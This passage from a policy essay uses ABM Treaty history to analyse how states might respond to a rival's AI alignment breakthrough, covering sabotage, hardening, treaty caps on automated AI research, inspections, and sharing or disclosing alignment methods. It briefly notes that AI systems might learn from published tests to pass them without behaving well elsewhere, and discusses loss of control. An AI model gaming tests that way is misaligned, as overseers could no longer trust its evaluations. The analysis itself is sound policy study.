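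Racing to build AI costs far more than adding warheads did. The rival needs advanced chips, and American export controls are meant to keep them from China. Even if the rival succeeded, it would only have a powerful system of its own, which would not make the leader more careful.

**Sabotage** is the response that the theory of MAIM most suggests, but the missile-defense record offers the least support for it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race as a game in which the United States and China each choose once. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, and the prospect of later retaliation may make them hold back. The paper goes on to study such repeated games. A rival that expected a single decisive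 moment would have less reason to care about later retaliation, so its situation would be closer to the one-shot game.

**Hardening against the leader** means making the rival harder to dominate. The rival could hide its missiles better, protect its computer networks and spread its AI work over more sites. This response has the best precedent, since nuclear powers have spent decades protecting their forces in silos and on submarines. Fearon expects that if any state tried to escape nuclear vulnerability with AGI, others would make a determined effort to restore that vulnerability, and he thinks even states without AGI would have many ways to do so. He also admits that such an arms race would be dangerous too.

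A rival would probably start by trying to copy the method while speeding up its own work and hardening its defenses. These steps require no attack and are useful even if the breakthrough turns out to be false. Quiet cyberattacks could easily accompany them. Open attacks would become likely only if the rival thought its other responses would come too late.

### The case for riding out a rival's lead

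Some RAND researchers think a state should prepare to survive a rival's lead instead of trying to prevent it. Under Mazarr's version, which he calls *Resilient Equilibrium*, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would gather better intelligence on how fast AI was advancing and on early signs of misuse or loss of control. It would also keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

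The most important part of Mazarr's plan is resilience. The United States would disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure, improve cybersecurity, and prepare hospitals, power companies and other essential services to keep working when systems fail. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depended on each side's inability to disarm the other, while MAIM depends on a permanent threat to attack first. Resilience would serve the same purpose as nuclear forces that can survive a first strike.

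Mazarr's proposal relies on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. Even very intelligent AI might make slow progress in biology or military strategy, where too many things interact unpredictably. Scientists would still have to verify its discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. If he is right, a rival would not face one decisive moment when it had to attack or submit.

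An alignment breakthrough could prove Mazarr wrong. A state might build increasingly capable AI systems for years but supervise them closely because it didn't trust them. If a breakthrough led it to trust them, it could suddenly give them much more freedom, and years of gradual progress might take effect within months. Mazarr concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change his conclusion, and that both governments' perceptions matter as much as the facts.

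Mazarr's plan also has a difficulty that nuclear strategists would recognize, which is that a rival can't tell why a state is fortifying its datacenters. Mazarr wants to protect them so that nobody is tempted to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to fortify them, because a protected datacenter makes a bid for dominance safer. Both effects are real. The trailing side could harden its datacenters with less risk of alarming anyone, since it is in no position to bid for dominance. The leader would need to do more to reassure its rival.

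Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy is also inspired by the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster however AI develops and to leave the government with as many choices as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down.

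Both plans are for the United States, and a country that had fallen behind would need its own. After an American alignment breakthrough, China could protect its submicrines and networks, keep its AI reasonably close to the leader's and wait to see how much of an advantage the breakthrough gave. Another RAND paper argues that resilience could let those who lose the initial race do better later, especially if AI accidents become more common. This advice would be sensible if nuclear deterrence held and the leader's advantage came slowly, but a government that expected to lose its independence within a year would find it hard to follow.

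### Months instead of decades

Time matters as much as cost. Chevaline took most of a decade to develop, and the United States worked on SDI for ten years without coming close to completing a shield. Golden Dome's rivals have until about 2035 to respond. An AI laboratory, by contrast, could start using a new training method within months, on computers it already has.

The table below uses invented times to show which responses a rival could complete before the leader gained an advantage it couldn't reverse.

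| Rival's response | Time it takes | If the leader needs 10 years | If the leader needs 30 months | If the leader needs 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a new missile or decoy | 8 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Building protected datacenters | 4 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Putting stored warheads on existing missiles | 1 year | In time | In time | Too late |
| Stealing and applying the method | 5 months | In time | In time | In time |
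| Preparing a cyberattack | 2 months | In time | In time | In time |

A rival with ten years to act can respond as states did to missile shields, but a rival with six months can only steal or sabotage. A faster breakthrough therefore makes an attack more likely, even if the rival is no more frightened or aggressive.

The rival can improve its position by preparing early. American planners in the 1960s prepared for a better Soviet missile shield than they had evidence for, and a government worried about AI could likewise spread out its datacenters, place spies in foreign laboratories or plan cyberattacks years before anyone claimed to have solved alignment. Much of the response could therefore come before the breakthrough, and an announcement might only set existing plans in motion. Early hardening would make a later attack less likely, because the rival would have something to rely on other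 than sabotage, while early preparation for sabotage would make an attack more likely.

How much time the rival has depends on what it fears. Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that companies' decisions already change the competitive balance in AI within weeks and months. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, new production methods and thousands of decisions before an army can use it. Both can be right, because a state might gain a large lead in AI in a few months and still need years to turn it into military power.

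Those years would give the rival time to add warheads and hide its submarines, but it might not be willing to wait. The RAND critics of MAIM argued that a state with superintelligence could prevent an attack on its AI program. A rival that believed this would think it had to act before the leader built superintelligence, however long the leader would then need to build weapons with it.

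## Choose a remedy: limits, sharing or disclosure

A rival would have less reason to attack in a hurry if the two sides had already agreed on what either could do with an alignment breakthrough. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement about missile shields in the ABM Treaty of 1972, which kept shields small for thirty years. Few people would want to limit alignment research in the same way, because a better method makes a disaster less likely for everyone.

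An agreement could instead limit what a breakthrough would allow its owner to do next. The owner could also share the method with its rivals, or disclose enough about it that they wouldn't have to guess.

### Kosygin's objection

In February 1967, four months before the Glassboro summit, Alexei Kosygin argued about missile defenses with British leaders in London. According to American notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), Foreign Secretary George Brown asked him to consider a mutual halt. Kosygin replied that the Americans seemed to prefer offensive weapons because they were cheaper. He asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

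But he also said he fully understood that one side's defenses lead the other to build more offensive weapons. He therefore knew McNamara's main argument before McNamara put it to him at Glassboro. He objected to limiting defenses alone because he expected the money saved to go into offensive weapons.

Kosygin took the same position at Glassboro. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a summary of the talks, reports that he was willing to consider offensive and defensive weapons together. President Johnson said he wanted that too and pressed for a date. Kosygin wouldn't give one, and said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

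Soviet officials also disagreed among themselves. In August 1967, a Soviet diplomat complained that opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that diplomats couldn't answer (National Security Archive, 1967). The American who recorded the complaint thought he meant the Soviet military.

### Why Soviet leaders changed their minds

In April 1970 American negotiators proposed that each side defend only its capital, and the Soviets were interested. Scientists claim some of the credit for this change in the Soviet position. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) describes talks in 1964 in which American scientists told senior Soviet colleagues that missile defenses would fail against a determined enemy and start an arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit such defenses. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, in Physics Today, reports that a group of Soviet scientists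 recalled in a 1980s letter that American physicists had persuaded the group's senior colleagues in the late 1960s.

Much of this evidence comes from the scientists themselves, who had reason to remember their influence as large. Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews for *Unarmed Forces* and still concluded that such contacts were at times crucial to Soviet policy. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* covers the meetings where many of these scientists talked. It argues more modestly that the meetings made Soviet negotiators keener on strict limits, but that the two sides might have reached a treaty anyway.

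Soviet leaders also had practical reasons to accept limits on missile shields. In August 1970 CIA analysts reported that Moscow had scaled back its own shield, probably because an attacker could overwhelm it or exhaust its interceptors. Meanwhile, the United States had started building a shield called Safeguard, which worried Soviet negotiators. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) includes the documents that show this. Scientists probably found it easier to persuade Soviet leaders that shields were futile once those leaders were disappointed with their own shield and could trade it for limits on the American one.

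### How the negotiators settled on the limits

The American government wasn't united either. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest". A ban would make the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike, and Kissinger thought this might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. He valued missile defenses for the same reason Andropov later gave for fearing them. Kissinger's advice is some of the best evidence that Soviet fears were reasonable, since it was confidential and he had no reason to exaggerate the danger.

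The limits came more from bargaining than from strategy. Kissinger wanted sites to protect missile silos, but privately admitted that he had no military rationale for them. His staff estimated that in the worst case, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defense. In March 1971 the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviets, who thought the idea absurd. The two countries eventually settled on two sites each.

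Congress's reluctance to pay for Safeguard made the treaty easier to reach. Both governments were giving up something they doubted was worth the money. An agreement to limit AI research would probably be harder to reach, since a government that trusted its alignment method might think it was giving up the most valuable technology in history.

### The terms

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, chiefly barred each side from defending its whole territory or preparing a base for doing so. Each could have one site around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per side. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow, and the Americans kept one in North Dakota that Congress soon closed.

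Most of the other articles blocked ways around this rule. The parties could not develop, test or deploy defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on vehicles. They could not give air-defense missiles the ability to stop intercontinental ones. They could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward, where the radars would do little to guide interceptors over the interior.

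Each side checked the other's compliance mainly with satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. Inspectors didn't have to enter either country, because a national shield needs large radars, which take years to build and are easy to photograph. A joint commission met to settle doubtful cases. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk.

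### The disputes that weakened the treaty

In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the border. The Soviets denied it until 1989, when they admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and they never finished it. The United States detected the violation by satellite before it had any military effect, but the joint commission couldn't settle the matter while relations were bad.

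The next dispute was over what the treaty covered. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) explains that in 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad interpretation", under which it could develop and test defenses based on new physical principles, such as lasers. In 1971 Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, had already warned that an agreement that failed to define an ABM system might limit only launchers, interceptors and radars. Nixon told the delegation that neither side should be able to get around the treaty with future technology. The US Senate defended this narrower reading, mainly because it didn't want presidents to reinterpret treaties without its consent, and the Clinton administration confirmed it in 1993.

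At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to cut strategic forces by half immediately and eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years, if both sides promised not to leave the ABM Treaty during that time. The Soviets had first wanted a promise of 15 to 20 years, according to Nazarkin (2021). Gorbachev also wanted to keep tests of space-based defenses inside laboratories. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Podvig thinks the offer may have been propaganda that the Soviet military had not approved. The following year, Moscow stopped linking progress on offensive weapons to the treaty.

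In the 1990s the United States and Russia tried to draw a line between defenses against short-range missiles, which were permitted, and defenses against long-range missiles, which were forbidden. The Americans proposed that a system be legal if nobody had tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometers per second. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors, because a system can be better than its tests show. In 1993 a Pentagon review found that testing a new system called THAAD would break the treaty. Two years later, with the talks stuck, the United States unilaterally declared that THAAD complied. Agreements signed in 1997 settled the rules for slower interceptors, but Podvig writes that they did not solve the more serious problem of faster ones.

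George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it withdrew six months later to build the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Russia called the withdrawal "a mistake" but said at the time that it didn't feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017). Putin later gave the withdrawal as the reason for several new weapons. The treaty had let both countries plan around small missile defenses for three decades, but it could not bind a government that no longer saw any value in mutual vulnerability.

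### What an AI agreement could limit

The most dangerous thing that an alignment breakthrough would unlock is probably an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja proposed as a redline for sabotage. Governments could also make it the subject of a treaty. Here is how the ABM Treaty's main terms might carry over:

| ABM Treaty | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
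| No defense of the whole country | AI systems may not run AI research without human approval at agreed points | People already use AI in research, so the parties have to agree on when help becomes control |
| One site with 100 interceptors | A cap on the computing power for automated research, in a few declared datacenters | Better algorithms get more research out of the same computers |
| No mobile or space-based systems | No automated research outside the declared datacenters | Many small sites are hard to find |
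| No upgrading of air-defense missiles | No switching of commercial datacenters to automated research | The owner may only need to change the software |
| No transfer to other countries | None | A ban on transfer would keep safety methods from countries that need them |
| Six months' notice | A longer notice period, with the cap still in force | A state that fears losing a race won't want to wait |

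Six months' notice of withdrawal, which the ABM Treaty required, may be too short for a treaty limiting AI. When Bush's notice period ended, the United States still had no working national missile defense, so Russia had years to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a possible recursion that speeds up AI development tenfold. At that rate, a state that started one when its notice expired would make five years of ordinary progress in the next six months. A better clause might require the withdrawing state to raise the cap in steps, so that its rival could watch what happened at each one.

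The dispute over THAAD also shows the risk of basing limits on test results. If an agreement banned only AI systems that had scored above some level on a test, a developer could comply by not running the test. A rule about what AI systems are allowed to do would be harder to evade but also harder to check.

### What inspectors could count

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that arms-control treaties are rare because transparency conflicts with security, an explanation they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but whatever else they see may help a rival attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this conflict is mildest when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and armed forces.

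AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty on all of it to fail. They are more hopeful about a treaty that covers only superintelligence projects. Such a project would need enormous datacenters, which satellites can see, and a state could keep its military AI in separate buildings, where inspectors wouldn't see it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips could catch some of what satellites missed.

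They concede that this would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. A recursion poses a further problem, because a datacenter where AI systems do research may look the same from orbit as one that serves customers. Inspectors would have to go inside, where they could count the chips assigned to research, read the records of who approved each experiment and interview the staff. But those records would also contain the laboratory's most valuable secrets. Locks on the chips could reduce this conflict between inspection and secrecy by preventing anyone from starting a very large run without permission from both governments.

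A treaty could not limit the alignment method itself in this way, because the method offers inspectors almost nothing to count.

Inspections don't have to be perfect. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. Suppose that a breakthrough has raised the payoff for racing alone to 12, and that inspectors catch a cheater with probability *d*, early enough for the rival to join the race. Cheating is then worth

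12 × (1 − d) + 1 × d

This is less than 10 if *d* is above 18 percent. If the payoff for racing alone is 30, inspectors have to catch 69 percent of cheaters. Modest inspections could therefore deter a slightly tempted state, but a state that expected to dominate the world would need much closer watching. Inspections won't deter cheating if the cheater can finish before the rival responds.

A treaty would also have to cover the companies that build the most powerful systems. Each government would need legal power to inspect the laboratories in its own country before it could promise the other anything. The US-China AI dialogue could become a counterpart to the ABM Treaty's joint commission, but for now it has no limits to supervise.

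### Reagan's offer to share SDI

Reagan tried to calm Soviet fears by promising to share SDI once it worked. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev said he couldn't take this seriously, since the Americans wouldn't even share oil equipment, machine tools or machinery for dairies. His disbelief was sensible. The United States restricted exports of far less sensitive technology, and a later president could have broken the promise. Sharing would also have shown Soviet engineers how to get past the American shield. (The ABM Treaty banned the transfer of missile defenses to other states, so on a literal reading it would have had to change too.)

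The idea became more popular as relations improved. In October 1991 Gorbachev agreed to discuss limited defenses, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed that Russia and the United States build and run a global system together. The two presidents endorsed the concept that June. But Podvig writes that the United States was never really interested in Russian technology, and that neither side was ready to deal with the bureaucratic problems. In September the United States made a proposal that would have removed most of the treaty's limits and did not mention cooperation.

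An alignment method should be easier to share than a missile shield because it has to control the recipient's own AI rather than stop the recipient's missiles. Its owner can therefore share it and keep most of its own protection. The owner can also share the method today, whereas Reagan could only promise to share a system that nobody had built.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States did share one nuclear safety idea with the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s American engineers developed the *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working without a code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, and his officials described the idea publicly, partly so that the Soviets would hear of it. An unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States wanted Soviet weapons to have good locks too.

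Sharing the device itself was harder. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered giving these locks to Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001. The administration decided that the law didn't allow this, and spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal in other ways. The Pakistanis also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

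A government offered a finished AI system by a rival would have the same fear. It would more readily trust a published method that its own researchers could reproduce. Sharing may also have a drawback. A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons can give the weapons to more units, and a state with a good alignment method can likewise give its AI systems more to do.

### Publishing alignment methods

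*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an online essay, argues that states should publish their alignment methods in full, including code, training procedures and tests. It claims that states would lose almost nothing by doing this, because alignment methods "don't help you win wars", and that every country's AI would become safer. It also calls for outsiders to reproduce the results before anyone deploys a system, and for international inspections like those for nuclear materials.

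The essay admits that some methods, such as RLHF, also make a system more capable. It proposes publishing tests and monitoring tools freely, removing sensitive details from mixed methods, and accepting a small loss where that isn't possible. This is a reasonable way to sort methods, but the claim about wars is wrong, because a method that makes AI systems obedient also makes them more useful to an army or a dictator.

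Publishing how a safeguard works may also make it easier for a rival to tamper with. AI systems might learn from published tests how to pass them without behaving well elsewhere.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, offers a more careful way to choose. They ask whether cooperation in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm, and conclude that verification research and shared protocols may be suitable. Verification seems an especially good place to start, because the inspections described above don't fully exist yet and neither side will trust tools that the other built alone.

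### When sharing reduces accidents

Sharing makes each project safer but may lead to more projects. Suppose that the leader is 80 percent likely to go ahead with superintelligence and that its method is 90 percent likely to keep the system under control. A rival that goes ahead without the method has only a 10 percent chance of keeping control. If the leader shares the method, the rival is also 80 percent likely to go ahead, and its chance of keeping control rises to 90 percent. The table assumes that the two projects fail independently, and all its figures are invented.

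| Situation | Chance that at least one state loses control if the leader keeps the method | The same chance if the leader shares it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is afraid, and only 10% likely to go ahead without the method | 16% | 15% |
| The rival is already racing, and 70% likely to go ahead without the method | 66% | 15% |
| The rival is afraid, and the method really works only half the time | 45% | 64% |

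If the rival is already racing, sharing prevents most of the danger and removes very little restraint. If fear was holding the rival back, the two effects nearly cancel, and the expected number of states that go ahead rises from 0.9 to 1.6. That might still be an improvement for a rival that fears domination, since it would no longer face a single superintelligence under someone else's control. It would be worse for anyone who thinks no government should have such a system.

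Sharing a bad method is dangerous because it spreads false confidence. In the last row, both states trust a method that fails half the time, and the chance of a disaster rises by 19 percentage points.

### Disclosure and prior agreement

A leader can disclose its plans and test results without giving away the method. In 1999 the Arms Control Association's *National Missile Defense* proposed something similar for the planned American shield. Russia, and eventually China, would receive the shield's tracking data at the same time as the United States, along with the algorithms needed to interpret them. They would see what the operators saw but could not control the interceptors. The United States never built this arrangement into its shield.

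A laboratory could likewise let foreign scientists watch its most important safety tests, and it could report failures as well as successes. This would help most with the misreadings described earlier, in which a rival attacks because of an exaggerated claim, or relaxes because it doesn't realize the leader believes a false one. Disclosure would help less with a rival that thinks domination is as bad as a runaway AI, because learning that the leader's method worked would give that rival more reason to expect the leader to go ahead.

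To reassure that rival, the leader would have to agree on how it would use the AI. Some advocates of cooperation want governments to negotiate permitted uses and an alignment standard before anyone deploys a very powerful system. Medical research and clean energy should be easy to agree on. Physics research would be harder because it could lead to new weapons, and even a system for preventing catastrophes might require surveillance that other states would resent. The rival would also need a way to check that the leader kept its word after gaining the more powerful system.

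### Matching the remedy to the answers

The answers to the earlier questions determine which remedy makes sense. A judge can work through them in this order:

1. Find out what was restraining the leader and each country that might receive the method. If none of them was holding back for fear of its own AI, sharing a sound method prevents accidents and removes little restraint. If fear was holding some of them back, agree on limits before sharing.
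2. Look at the tests. If outsiders haven't confirmed that the method works on more capable systems, the leader should disclose its results and failures but not present the method as a solution. It should keep people in charge of AI research in the meantime.
3. Ask what partial confidence would permit. If the method is good enough for ordinary systems but not for a superintelligence, share it for the first purpose and limit the second.
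4. Apply Nitze's conditions. If an attacker could break the safeguards, withhold the details that would help and seek a mutual promise not to tamper. If assurance costs much more as systems grow, cap their growth until researchers catch up.
5. Check how much power the method adds. Publish tests and monitoring tools. Share methods that make AI systems much more capable or obedient only with states that accept inspections.
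6. Consider what the rival fears. Sharing and disclosure can reassure a rival that mainly fears an accident. One that fears domination will want limits on how the leader uses its AI, and evidence that it can check for itself.
7. Estimate how long the rival would have to respond. If it would have years, inspections and a notice period may be enough. If it would have only months, the two sides need an agreement before anyone claims a breakthrough.
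8. If they can't reach one, the leader can still publish its safety tests, admit outside evaluators and hand over research to AI systems in small steps that others can see. The rival can protect its own forces and networks, which will make it less dependent on the leader's promises.
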